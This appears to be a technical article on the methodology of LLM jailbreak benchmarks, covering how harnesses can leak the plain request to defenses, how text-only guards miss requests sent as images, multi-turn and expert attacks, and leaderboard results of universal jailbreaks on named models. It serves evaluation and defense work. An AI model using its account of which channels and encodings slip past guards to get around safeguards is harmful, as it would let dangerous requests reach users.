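# Gaps between attacker inputs and recorded benchmark items in LLM jailbreak evaluation

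## What is recorded, what is sent and what the defense reads

A jailbreak is an input that leads a large language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as malware or a phishing email. Researchers compare jailbreaks and the defenses against them on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a fixed set of harmful requests and software that alters each request, sends it to a model and counts how often the model complies. Researchers report the results in a table, as a percentage for each attack and defense.

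The meaning of that percentage depends on which version of the request the defense read, which the table usually omits. An attacker who disguises a request sends only the disguised version, but the benchmark also stores the plain one. If the software passes the plain version to the defense, the score describes a system that nobody can deploy, because the plain version never arrives in real use.

### The parts of an evaluation

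Every evaluation of this kind starts from a *recorded request* q, which plainly states the harmful thing the attacker wants. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) contains 510 of these requests, 110 of which refer to an accompanying image. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) contains 100 and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic, to check whether defenses refuse too much.

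An attack turns q into the *attacker input*, which is a text t and sometimes an image i. An *encoded attack* is one that disguises the request, so that t differs from q. The *target model* is the language or vision-language model that receives the attacker input, and the *judge* is a classifier or another model that labels the response as harmful or as a refusal. The *harness* is the software that loads the requests, applies attacks and defenses, queries the model and scores the answers.

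Mazeika and colleagues divide defenses into two groups. Model-level defenses change the target model, for instance through safety training. System-level defenses leave the model as it is and add something around it. The simplest is a *guard*, a separate classifier that blocks an input or passes it unchanged to the target model. More elaborate defenses send a model several questions before releasing an answer, and each question is a template with a blank. A *slot* is any place in a template or classifier call that the harness fills with text.

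Problems can arise when a defense's slots are filled. A model-level defense has no slots because it works on whatever the target model receives, so the large comparison in *HarmBench*, which concentrated on model-level defenses, was not exposed to these problems. A system-level defense has at least one slot, and somebody has to write the line of code that fills it, which is easy to overlook. The *HarmBench* pipeline has three steps: generate the attack texts, generate the model's completions, and classify the completions. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a later harness, likewise separates datasets, execution and judging. In both, the code that fills a defense's slots would run somewhere inside the middle step.

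### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a benchmark treats folding paper boats as forbidden knowledge. Its recorded request q is "Explain how to fold a paper boat". The attack reverses the word order, so t is "boat paper a fold to how Explain". There is no image.

The harness sends t to a guard trained on ordinary sentences. The guard does not flag the scrambled words and passes them to the target model, which reconstructs their order and explains the folds. The judge then receives q and the response, labels the response as fulfilling q, and records a successful attack.

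Changing one line of the harness can put q in the guard's slot while leaving the attack, guard, target model and judge the same. The guard then detects a request about paper boats and blocks it. The target model never runs, and a fixed refusal message replaces its answer. The judge compares the refusal with q and records a failed attack.

| Stage | Guard's slot holds t | Guard's slot holds q |
|---|---|---|
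| Benchmark stores | Explain how to fold a paper boat | Explain how to fold a paper boat |
| Attacker sends | boat paper a fold to how Explain | boat paper a fold to how Explain |
| Guard reads | boat paper a fold to how Explain | Explain how to fold a paper boat |
| Target model receives | boat paper a fold to how Explain | nothing, because the guard blocks |
| Judge reads | q and the folding instructions | q and the refusal message |
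| Verdict | attack succeeded | attack failed |

Real harnesses handle the same texts. The records that Chao and colleagues publish have separate fields for the goal (q), the prompt that the attack produced (t), the response and the verdict. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a paired design in which the harness submits each seed request directly as a baseline, then again under the same conditions after a jailbreak transformation. In the direct submission q and t are identical, so using one where the other belongs changes nothing. The error can appear only when the attack disguises the request, so a harness can pass every test on plain requests and still contain it.

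### Attack success rate and the two protocols

The usual score is the *attack success rate*, or ASR: the share of recorded requests for which the judge finds a harmful response. Write J(q, y) = 1 if the judge finds that response y fulfils request q in a harmful way, and 0 otherwise. For n recorded requests with one response each,

ASR = (1/n) × the sum of J(q, y) over the n requests.

A lower attack success rate is safer, but papers calculate the rate differently when an attack gets several tries, as it often does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a common formula that counts a request as a success if any of its responses passes the judge. The formula in *HarmBench* instead averages over the attack texts for each request. If one attack text in ten works on a request, the averaging formula gives 10% for that request and the any-success formula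 gives 100%. Two papers can therefore report different rates for identical responses.

The judge takes q as an argument in all of these formulas, as it should, because whether a response is a successful jailbreak depends on what the attacker wanted. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate judges on difficult cases, including harmful responses that answer a different request from the one under test. A judge without q can't distinguish these from successes. Disguising the request can also make responses harder to judge. Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 responses from one model to requests translated into low-resource languages, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English. A check that only looks for words of refusal counts such a reply as a jailbreak. *JailMeter* (2026) instead uses a judging procedure that removes the noise the attack introduced and keeps the evidence relevant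 to the original question, which requires the judge to have that question.

The judge can be given q because it scores the response after the attack, and its verdict is recorded in a table without affecting what the attacker receives. A defense acts on the response during the attack, when q may exist only in the attacker's head. Some defenses also contain their own judge. SemanticSmooth, for example, generates several paraphrases of an input and uses an internal judge to choose among the answers. That judge is part of the defense, so, like a guard, it should not be given q.

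Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) turned this distinction into two evaluation protocols in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. D(t, i | s) is the defended system's response to the attacker input (t, i) when its slots hold the text s.

- In the *deployable protocol*, every slot holds only what the attacker sent, and the judge scores J(q, D(t, i | t)).
- In the *granted protocol*, one or more slots hold the recorded request behind an encoded attack. With all of them filled that way, the judge scores J(q, D(t, i | q)).

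In each expression, q is legitimate at the front but not after the bar. A guard that accepts images also receives i under either protocol. The *grant inflation* is deployable ASR minus granted ASR, the number of percentage points by which the defense looks better than it could in use. It is 100 points on the one-item boat benchmark. Zhang and colleagues measured 24 to 47 points for a real guard, though their preprint is the only source for those measurements. The rule that a defense should read the attacker's version is older, and Zhang and colleagues credit an earlier toolbox, *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), with including it in the formal definition that covers fifteen implemented defenses.

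A defense may try to undo the disguise itself, which is fair because all its information comes from the attacker. For instance, the guard in the example could recover q from t by first trying to read the words backwards. Zhang and colleagues point to concurrent work on guards that decode an input before classifying it, which help only when the decoding succeeds. The granted protocol in effect gives every defense a decoder that never errs and takes no compute.

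The other case is a defense that wraps the user's text in safety instructions and sends the whole to the target model, so the defense reads the same text that the target model receives. Replacing that text with q would remove the attack and leave the target model with a plain request, so the result would not measure anything about encoded attacks under either protocol. The distinction applies only where the harness can fill a slot without changing what the target model is first asked to answer.

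### Three gaps

A defense's score can go wrong in three places along this path, and the repairs differ.

The benchmark may leave out inputs that an attacker is free to send. Chao and colleagues state that their rules do not let the attacker modify the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or write the opening words of the model's response, and that they test text only. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that work on the input, results from single-turn attacks did not predict the outcome of multi-turn conversations for any of the six models. A score with this gap can be accurate for the inputs tested, but it is a mistake to apply it to other kinds of input, which need to be tested too.

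Adding more inputs does not fix a harness that gives the defense information it would lack in use. The score is wrong even for the attacks that the evaluators did run, and further encoded attacks would produce results with the same fault. How common this is remains unclear. Zhang and colleagues read the released code of four other harnesses and of the benchmark itself. They found records that store the plain request alongside the attacker's text, which makes a mix-up possible, but no published number that such a mix-up had inflated. The only actual case they can show is in their own measurements. They call the problem a structural hazard and explicitly do not claim a field-wide error, which seems right given that they examined five code bases.

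The published record may not let anyone else determine which text the defense read. According to Zhang and colleagues, a defense's reported configuration does not include what filled its slots, so a run under the granted protocol finishes normally and produces a lower ASR with no visible anomaly. Complaints about missing information are older and concern defenses as well as attacks. Chao and colleagues built their repository because many authors withheld their adversarial prompts or their code. Even a record with separate fields for goal and prompt shows only what the attacker wanted and what the attacker sent, not which of the two reached a slot inside the defense. Evaluators may therefore have filled every slot correctly and still have published nothing that would prove it.

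### Earlier work on flawed robustness evaluations

A similar problem arose in machine learning with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, to make a classifier err. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a family of defenses seemed robust only because their evaluations were broken. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error. A defense can scramble the gradient, intentionally or not. The search then fails and the defense looks strong, but the inputs that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who knows about the scrambling can find them another way. Athalye and colleagues asked for testable claims that state the defense's accuracy, the limit on the alteration and the attacker's access. They also asked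 for complete specifications of defenses, including all settings, and found that complete source code was available for four of the defenses they studied.

A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most proposed defenses are soon found to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely, and set out how to do better. A defense needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. By default, the attacker is assumed to know how the defense works, except for small, replaceable secrets such as a key. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. Evaluators must then try adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defense. According to Zhang and colleagues, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) made such adaptation a requirement in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.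 Chao and colleagues applied the requirement to jailbreaks, arguing that attack texts developed against an undefended model give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve against the defended one.

All of this work examines whether the attack was strong enough. The checklist by Carlini and colleagues has dozens of items on threat models, attack settings and sanity tests, but none covers what information the defense received. Earlier authors limited what an evaluation may withhold from the attacker, while Zhang and colleagues ask the "mirror-image question" of what it may give to the defender.

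A stronger attack may not expose the problem. Under the deployable protocol, the guard's verdict depends on t, so an attacker can change it by finding a better disguise, but under the granted protocol it depends on q, and no choice of t can change it. An evaluator who tries increasingly sophisticated encodings under the granted protocol will see the guard block the same requests each time and may mistake this for robustness. The preprint's results are consistent with this, since the guard blocked 98 of 100 requests under both of the encodings tested when it read q. The argument is weaker for a defense whose final answer also depends on t through other calls, because a better attack can still change part of the result. Even then, the evaluator could not tell from that change which text was in the slots.

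A 2019 recommendation by Carlini and colleagues would have helped, though they made it for a different reason. They wanted authors to release a one-line script that runs the full defense on a given input, because the code that produces a paper's results is usually built for speed and is hard for outsiders to check. If the script takes only the attacker input, it has no argument for passing in q. Running it on the stored attack texts and comparing its output with the published responses would show whether someone could actually deploy the defense in the paper.

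## Checking that the benchmark covers what an attacker can send

A score from text-only requests does not measure how a system responds to images, even if the harness filled every slot correctly. Checking an evaluation therefore starts with listing the inputs the deployed system accepts from a stranger and comparing them with the inputs the benchmark sends. This requires only the documentation for both.

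### Listing what the interface accepts

The list should describe the product as people use it, because the same model can be available through several interfaces. On a chat page, users can typically send text and images over many turns, but only the operator can write the system prompt. A programming interface (API) often lets the caller write the system prompt as well as earlier turns of the conversation, including replies that the model never gave. A system that reads web pages or calls tools also receives input from people who never talk to it. Zhang and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues (2023) with establishing that an attack can arrive in content that the system retrieves.

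*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, names five layers of input that an attack can manipulate: the system prompt, the message history, the user's prompt, tool definitions and results, and follow-up turns sent after the model has replied. An evaluator can start with this list and should add the channels each layer accepts, the number of attempts an attacker gets, and any settings the caller can choose, such as how long the model reasons before answering. The table applies this list to the two evaluations examined in the rest of the section.

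| What an attacker may control | Channel experiment by Zhang and colleagues | Leaderboard by Timm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the user's message | yes | yes |
| Attached image | yes, showing the request as plain text | yes, among the media conversions |
| Turns after the first reply | no | yes, scripted in advance |
| New attempts that respond to a refusal | no | no |
| System prompt and earlier turns | no | unclear |
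| Tool definitions and results | no | on the list of layers, but no agent runs |
| Caller's settings | fixed | fixed for each model and stage |

The entry is "unclear" because two passages are hard to reconcile. The leaderboard's catalogue of techniques includes invented earlier turns and personas set up in the system prompt, but the description of the runs is that each attack was sent as a single user message, optionally with scripted follow-ups. Read literally, this means the persona was in the user message, which models trust less than a system prompt. Anyone applying the results to an API that exposes the system prompt would need to ask where the persona was placed.

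An untested row matters only if the product has the corresponding feature. *JailbreakBench* bans changes to the system prompt, which is reasonable for a chat page but leaves a gap for an API. A reviewer can usually find such restrictions in a benchmark's threat model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, for example, has one section on the system and threat model and another on the scope and selection of attacks.

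The list also needs updating whenever the interface changes. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of GPT-4o by Ying and colleagues, which found that the model handled text more safely than its predecessor, but that its new audio channel allowed attacks that the two older channels did not.

### The same words as text and as an image

Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when a defense doesn't cover one of these rows. They sent each of 100 *HarmBench* requests in two ways. In the text condition, t was the recorded request q and there was no image. In the image condition, i was a picture of q in ordinary type, and t was a fixed sentence telling the model to answer the question in the picture. Neither condition scrambled or translated the request, so a guard that missed the picture missed a plainly written harmful request. Before the run, they checked that the image condition contained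 100 images and exactly one distinct text.

Of the three guards tested, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 accept only text, while GuardReasoner-VL accepts text and images. Each block produces a fixed refusal message, so exact string matching can count blocks without a judge.

The researchers then repeated both conditions with harmless requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark for measuring how often systems refuse requests they should answer. One set contains requests chosen because they are easily mistaken for harmful ones, and the other contains ordinary requests. The table gives the blocks per 100 requests, with InternVL3, an open-weight vision-language model, as the target.

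| Guard | Channel | Harmful | Harmless but hard | Harmless and ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The two text guards gave the same verdict on all 300 image inputs, which ranged from plainly harmful to plainly innocuous. The harmful column alone might suggest that they are poor at recognizing harm in pictures, but the harmless columns make this implausible, because a poor classifier would probably block a few requests in each column, rightly or wrongly. Zhang and colleagues define discrimination as the harmful block rate minus the harmless block rate. For Llama Guard 3, it is 71 points on the hard set and 80 on the ordinary set when the requests arrive as text,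 and exactly zero on both when they arrive as images.

A guard that gives the same verdict on every item may not be receiving the images, or it may be receiving them and ignoring them. Zhang and colleagues accept that block counts cannot distinguish these cases. Here, the guard could not have received the images, because neither text guard has an image input and the harness drops the image before calling it. The guard received only the same harmless sentence 300 times and correctly passed it each time. Since both text guards are deterministic, a single call would have been enough to predict the entire row.

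An evaluator can run the same test on an unfamiliar guard by sending harmful and harmless requests through each channel and looking for a channel where the verdict never changes. If the guard runs on a vendor's servers, a constant verdict still shows that the channel has no working protection, but doesn't show why. The result for text guards doesn't apply to a pipeline that extracts the text from images before calling the guard.

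GuardReasoner-VL closes the gap, but a guard that blocked everything would do just as well on harmful requests, so the harmless columns are needed here too. It blocks 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests that arrive as images, so it does distinguish them from harmful ones, but it blocks 81 of the hard harmless requests. Its rates in text are similar, which suggests that the difficulty of the request causes the false alarms more than the channel does. Because the two harmless sets give such different rates, Zhang and colleagues make no claim about how often a deployed guard would block legitimate users.

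### What an uncovered channel costs

How much harm gets through depends on the model behind the guard. Zhang and colleagues ran the harmful requests on InternVL3 and on Pixtral, another open-weight vision-language model, and recorded these attack success rates in percent:

| Guard | InternVL3, text | InternVL3, image | Pixtral, text | Pixtral, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 45 | 60 |
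| WildGuard | 0 | 7 | 0 | 59 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 61 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

InternVL3 refuses most of these requests without help, so a guard that sees no images makes little difference. Pixtral answers many of them. There, WildGuard brings attack success down from 45% to 0% in text but only from 60% to 59% in images. An evaluator who had tested only InternVL3 would have seen single-digit rates in both channels and might have concluded that WildGuard protected both. The first row of the table prevents that mistake, and it has to be measured separately for each channel. (Dividing the refusals between guard and model takes a further calculation.)

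The block counts for the two text guards are identical on both targets, but a guard's verdict depends only on its input, and the inputs were the same. The repetition therefore checks the harness and adds no new evidence about the guards. InternVL3 refused 75 of the 100 image requests with no guard, but 91 with either text guard in front of it, even though those guards blocked nothing and passed the requests on unchanged. The preprint does not explain the difference. The attack success rates in the three conditions are within two points of each other, so the comparison of harm still holds, but these refusal counts should be treated with some caution.

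A defense can also lose its effect when an attack includes an image, even if the defense receives the attack's text. SAGE is a set of safety instructions that asks the model to analyze each request for harm before answering. Zhang and colleagues gave these instructions to four hosted models as a system message and sent encoded attacks as text, with and without an image of the same text. On GPT-4o mini, adding the image raised attack success under one encoding from 7% to 43% with SAGE, but lowered it slightly without SAGE, from 58% to 52%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the image changed attack success with SAGE by at most three percentage points. How well written safety instructions work when images are added therefore varies between models, and an evaluator has to measure it on the model that will be deployed.

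### Images that repeat the text

A benchmark can include images without testing the image channel. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a fault that works in the opposite direction from the channel experiment. The text of a test item spells out the danger in the picture, so a model can refuse based on the text alone. They call this visual safety information leakage. Let J be a classifier that labels an input safe or unsafe. An unsafe pair of text t and image i leaks if J(t, i) = J(t), meaning that the text alone gets the same label as the pair.

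Hu and colleagues calculated two rates for each of four datasets to see how often an item's danger depends on its image. R1 is the share of image-text pairs that the classifier labels unsafe. R2 is the share for which it labels both the pair and the text alone unsafe. If R1 were much higher than R2, many items would be unsafe only because of their image.

| Dataset | R1 (%) | R2 (%) | Difference (points) |
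|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80 | 54.40 | 0.40 |
| JailbreakV, unaltered requests | 65.36 | 65.00 | 0.36 |
| *HarmBench*, multimodal part | 30.91 | 30.00 | 0.91 |
| VLSafe | 91.35 | 91.08 | 0.27 |

*HarmBench* has 110 multimodal requests, so a single request accounts for 0.91 points. A reviewer who marked images as covered because of those requests would probably be wrong.

These figures are limited by how well the classifier handles images. Hu and colleagues used a vision version of Llama Guard 3, and if that model made little use of the images, R1 and R2 would be close whether or not the text leaked. It labeled fewer than a third of the *HarmBench* pairs unsafe, although all of them were chosen to be harmful, so it clearly missed harmful content. Hu and colleagues partly addressed this weakness by also running GPT-4o as a second judge and showing individual leaking items from several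 datasets.

Their training experiment provides better evidence because it doesn't rely on a classifier reading images. They used only text examples to train a vision-language model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, to refuse harmful requests. Its rate of safe responses rose from 51% to 96% on SafeBench and from 25% to nearly 100% on VLSafe. The best method that trained on images and text together scored less than one point higher on either, so text-only training was enough to nearly saturate two image-safety benchmarks.

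To build a benchmark without leakage, Hu and colleagues created 2,241 new image-text pairs. They generated harmful requests and matching image descriptions, had GPT-4o rewrite the requests until the text was innocuous, produced or collected the images, and discarded pairs that did not match or turned out to be safe. One item combines a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about getting fast results with "this equipment". On this set, models trained on text alone did worse than those trained on both text and images. Some of the images are also fairly innocent on their own, so a guard that classifies text and images separately could miss the harm that comes from combining them.

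An evaluator can apply the same idea to a guard by rerunning the multimodal items without their images. If the guard blocks just as many, the items have tested its handling of text. They are still valid test items, since a real attacker may well describe in text what the picture shows, but the score belongs in the row for text. The channel experiment avoided this problem by using the same neutral sentence as the text every time.

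### The wording of the requests

A benchmark item can be the right kind of input but be worded in a way no attacker would use. *Intent Laundering* (2026) lists the most frequent words and short phrases in *HarmBench* and AdvBench, an older collection of harmful instructions. Openly incriminating expressions such as "commit identity theft" are unusually common in both, and the paper argues that even unskilled attackers rarely write this way. The argument is plausible, but counts of phrases in benchmarks show only how benchmark authors write. Testing the claim about attackers would require a sample of real malicious requests.

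Such samples are scarce in existing test sets. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of guards, drew on several collections in which language models had written many of the prompts. For one collection, people supplied some initial examples and a model extended them to 1,600. The comparison also used ToxicChat, which is based on real queries to a public demonstration of the Vicuna chatbot. Its language is therefore authentic, but the people using the demonstration were not necessarily planning crimes.

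In the channel experiment, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as text, but also 78 of the 100 harmless requests selected to be hard. Some of its perfect score may therefore come from reacting to alarming words, which a careful attacker could avoid. Llama Guard 3 blocked only 10 of those harmless requests, so guards probably differ in how much they react to such words.

Timm and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by writing two sets of 180 requests each. In the first, the technical content is harmful in itself and the request states no intent. They excluded requests that become ordinary once the stated purpose is removed, such as a question about obtaining a gun for a shooting. Specialists in weapons and cybersecurity reviewed this set. Requests in the second set state their harmful purpose openly. To pass, an attack must work on at least 75% of the two sets combined within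 a subject area. This requires success on at least half of each set, so an attack that works on only one style of wording fails. However, a language model also drafted most of these requests, and it is unknown how closely they resemble what malicious users write.

### Fixed prompts and live attackers

A person whose request is refused can rephrase it or try another approach, which a fixed prompt cannot do. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had human attackers hold multi-turn conversations to elicit 240 behaviors from *HarmBench*. The attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that had reported single-digit success rates for automated single-turn attacks. The 537 successful conversations contain 2,912 prompts, or between five and six each. Because the study replaced both software with people and single turns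 with conversations, it can't show which change contributed more. Either way, a single-turn benchmark leaves out two advantages that a real attacker has.

Later figures suggest that no simple correction can turn a single-turn score into a multi-turn one. *proprietary problems*, a report by Cisco, which sells security products, compares the two for 15 models. Attack success rose from about 3% in single-turn tests to 25% in multi-turn ones on GPT-5.4, and from 18% to 73% on Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 35 points on Amazon's Nova Lite. The two rates differ by more than 15 points for eight of the models, with the multi-turn rate higher for some and lower for others. For some models, then, the single-turn rate is not even a lower limit on the multi-turn rate. The caller's settings had a similarly large effect. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn rate by 45 points.

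### What the FAR.AI leaderboard measures

The leaderboard that FAR.AI published in July 2026 shows what a very large set of fixed attacks can achieve. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources: 23 that carry the harmful request, 21 that add something to support it, 17 that convert it to another form, and 6 follow-ups. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. Both groups were spread about evenly over the 23 request-carrying techniques.

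They ran the attacks on 360 requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they tested in three stages, handling each combination of attack, model and area separately.

1. Each attack tried 8 requests per area and had to succeed on at least 4.
2. The survivors tried 24 other requests in that area and again had to succeed on at least half.
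3. Those that remained tried all 72 requests in the area. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a *universal jailbreak*.

All the tests were direct chat requests sent through the providers' APIs, so they cover the model together with any filters the provider runs behind its API, and a refusal may come from either. They do not cover consumer apps or agents that use tools. Most models ran at a high reasoning level throughout, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium level in the first stage. That should have made them easier to break, so it does not explain why they did best.

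| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 cost $24. For the two models that resisted the attacks, the reported cost is a statistical lower limit.

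The difference between the random and expert columns is larger than it first appears, because the expert group was half the size. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert ones were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. Both groups used the same catalogue of techniques against the same models, so a score on fixed attacks depends heavily on who chose them.

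A zero in this table also doesn't rule out successful attacks. If a share p of all possible attacks worked, 1,000 independent random draws would all fail with probability (1 − p)^1000, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.3%. In a space of 100 million combinations, 0.3% is 300,000 attacks. That is a rough upper limit, and the true number could be zero.

The scoring is also more likely to have undercounted jailbreaks than overcounted them. Human testers labeled 600 responses, and the automated evaluators missed 24% of the real jailbreaks among them while wrongly flagging 2% of the other responses. If those error rates applied evenly, an attack scored at 75% in an area would have worked on about 98% of the requests there. They probably don't apply evenly, because two thirds of the sample was balanced to contain equal numbers of apparent successes and failures. Timm and colleagues say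 that their tests may have produced more jailbreaks than they counted.

The leaderboard leaves out attacks that look for weaknesses by adapting to the target's responses, and even its follow-up turns are fixed in advance. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Zhang and colleagues cite, that stronger, adaptive attacks get through defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with frontier laboratories, Davies reports that expert attackers broke every frontier model they tested, although safeguards had made this much harder. The talk discusses models from the generation of GPT-5, so it doesn't contradict the zeros for the newer models, but it is a reason not to treat those zeros as proof of safety.

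### The case for fixed prompts

Fixed prompts still have an advantage over live attackers because they give every model the same test. When Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert universal jailbreaks for biological requests fell from 10 to 0, while results in the other areas stayed level or got worse. If people had attacked each version afresh, the drop could have come from differences in the attackers' skill or from what they had learned on the first version. The channel experiment also relied on fixed prompts, sending each request through both channels so that it served as its own control.

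Stored prompts also take less work to run than adaptive attacks, which need a new search against each target. Timm and colleagues consider that search feasible for a handful of prompts but not for thousands of attacks on hundreds of requests. A stored prompt can be sent again after every update to a model or guard, but it becomes less useful once it is public, because providers patch attacks that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues therefore rewrote the techniques they found instead of copying them, and some evaluators keep their prompts private.

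Results from fixed attacks may roughly predict where an expert will succeed. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five subject areas, the average success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than discovering new ones. A low-effort random search is therefore a reasonable way to find the weak areas of a poorly defended model.

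The correlation provides no information about the two models that resisted every attack, and the leaderboard can't show an expert where to begin with them. A failed fixed attack rules out only that attack, so others may still work. An evaluator with a few days for live attacks will learn the most by testing the systems that passed the fixed test, since the others are already known to be vulnerable.

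## Tracing each text field through the harness

A benchmark can cover every channel an attacker has and still give the defense a text that no attacker sent. The attack success rate does not reveal this, but the code does, because the recorded request can reach a defense only if some line of the harness puts it there. An evaluator can look for that line in five steps:

1. List every text field in one benchmark record, including labels and stored answers.
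2. List every call the defense makes to a model or classifier, and the condition under which it makes the call.
3. For each slot in those calls, note which field fills it.
4. Ask whether a deployed system would hold that text at that moment.
5. Confirm the answer from the prompts the harness actually sent, not from its configuration.

When Zhang and colleagues audited other people's code, they asked how many text fields one example record contains and which field the defense's own call reads. Those two questions are enough to trace the text, but deciding whether a deployed system would hold that text requires knowledge of the product. Reading the stored prompts catches mistakes made in reading the code.

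### Listing the fields in one record

A record usually holds more text than the two versions of the request. In *JailbreakBench*, each row of the dataset has five fields, and the records that Chao and colleagues publish for each attack add the attack text, a response and a verdict. These are the fields that could help a defense:

| Field | Content | Would a deployed defense hold it? |
|---|---|---|
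| Goal | the recorded request q | only if the attacker sends it undisguised |
| Prompt | the attack text t | yes |
| Target | the start of an answer that complies with the goal | no |
| Behavior and category | labels such as "Phishing" and "Privacy" | no |
| Response | a model's stored answer to the attack text | no, though a defense that reads outputs would hold the answer from its own run |
| Jailbroken | the judge's verdict | no |

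An audit that searches only for the goal, the obvious leak, would miss leaks through the target text and the label. The target text typically restates the request as a promise to fulfil it, and a label such as "Phishing" gives a guard much of the information it needs.

The *JailbreakBench* interface makes the main mistake difficult. A caller runs a defense by passing it a prompt, and Chao and colleagues' printed example has no argument for the goal. However, their general function for querying a model takes a behavior label alongside the prompts and can optionally apply a defense. The label is probably for record keeping, but an auditor should trace it until it is clear that no defense reads it.

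Separate fields make it easier to spot when someone passes the wrong one, though they don't prevent it. A line of code that passes "goal" to a guard looks suspicious, unlike one that passes "query".

### Four defenses, call by call

A guard is the simplest case because it makes one call and has one slot, so one line of the harness determines what its verdict depends on.

ECSO makes up to four calls, all to the target model. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) based it on two observations about vision-language models. First, when they put 1,110 harmful questions with harmless pictures to five models, four gave a harmless answer only about 20% of the time, but all five nearly always did so when the picture was removed. Second, the models were good at recognizing harmful answers, and two of them classified over 95% of 1,000 sample answers correctly. ECSO therefore has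 the model answer, check its answer, and try again without the image if it judges the answer harmful.

Write F(i, t) for the target model's output given image i and text t. The calls are:

1. *Initial answer:* y₀ = F(i, t).
2. *Harm check:* s = F(i, check(t, y₀)). The template "check" puts the user's text next to the model's answer and asks whether the answer is harmful. If the model replies no, ECSO returns y₀ and stops.
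3. *Caption:* c = F(i, caption(t)). The model describes the image with the user's text in view, so that the description includes the details the text refers to.
4. *Rewritten answer:* y = F(no image, rewrite(c, t)). The model answers the user's text again, working from the caption, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The same t appears in all four lines. Under the granted protocol, q replaces t in the three templates but not in the first call. The model first answers the attack, and ECSO then reviews that answer as if the user had asked the plain question.

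The conditions for filling the slots matter as much as the slots. In the version Zhang and colleagues implemented, ECSO returns the initial answer immediately if the input has no image. Text-only tests therefore never fill any of the three slots, so they can't expose a harness that puts the wrong text in them. Attaching any image, even a blank white one, starts the harm check.

Gou and colleagues tested ECSO partly on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is usually in the picture and the text is innocuous. Their equations put the user's text in every slot, so the plain request should enter only if the model reads it from the picture. In one of their examples, the picture contains a phrase about hacking into a bank account, the caption transcribes it, and the model refuses on its second attempt. This is fair because ECSO recovered the request from what the attacker sent. But MM-SafetyBench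 also has text-only versions of its questions, which Gou and colleagues ran as a separate condition, so both versions were available in the same experiment. The equations show which version they meant to use, but confirming that the code used it would require the stored prompts.

SemanticSmooth, the defense described in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), makes ten altered copies of the user's text, using operations such as correcting the spelling, summarizing or translating. The target model answers each copy, an internal judge labels each answer as compliance or refusal, and the defense returns a random answer from the majority group. The rewriting may undo a disguise, because a summary can drop the fictional setting that made a harmful request look acceptable.

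In Zhang and colleagues' implementation, the internal judge has a slot for the user's query. The granted protocol fills that slot with the recorded request, q, but still makes the copies from t. This means q can change which answer the defense returns but not the wording of any answer, because the target model has already written them all.

SAGE wraps the user's text in its safety instructions, and the target model receives the wrapped text and nothing else from the user. Putting q in the wrapper would replace the attack, so Zhang and colleagues treat the granted protocol as undefined for SAGE.

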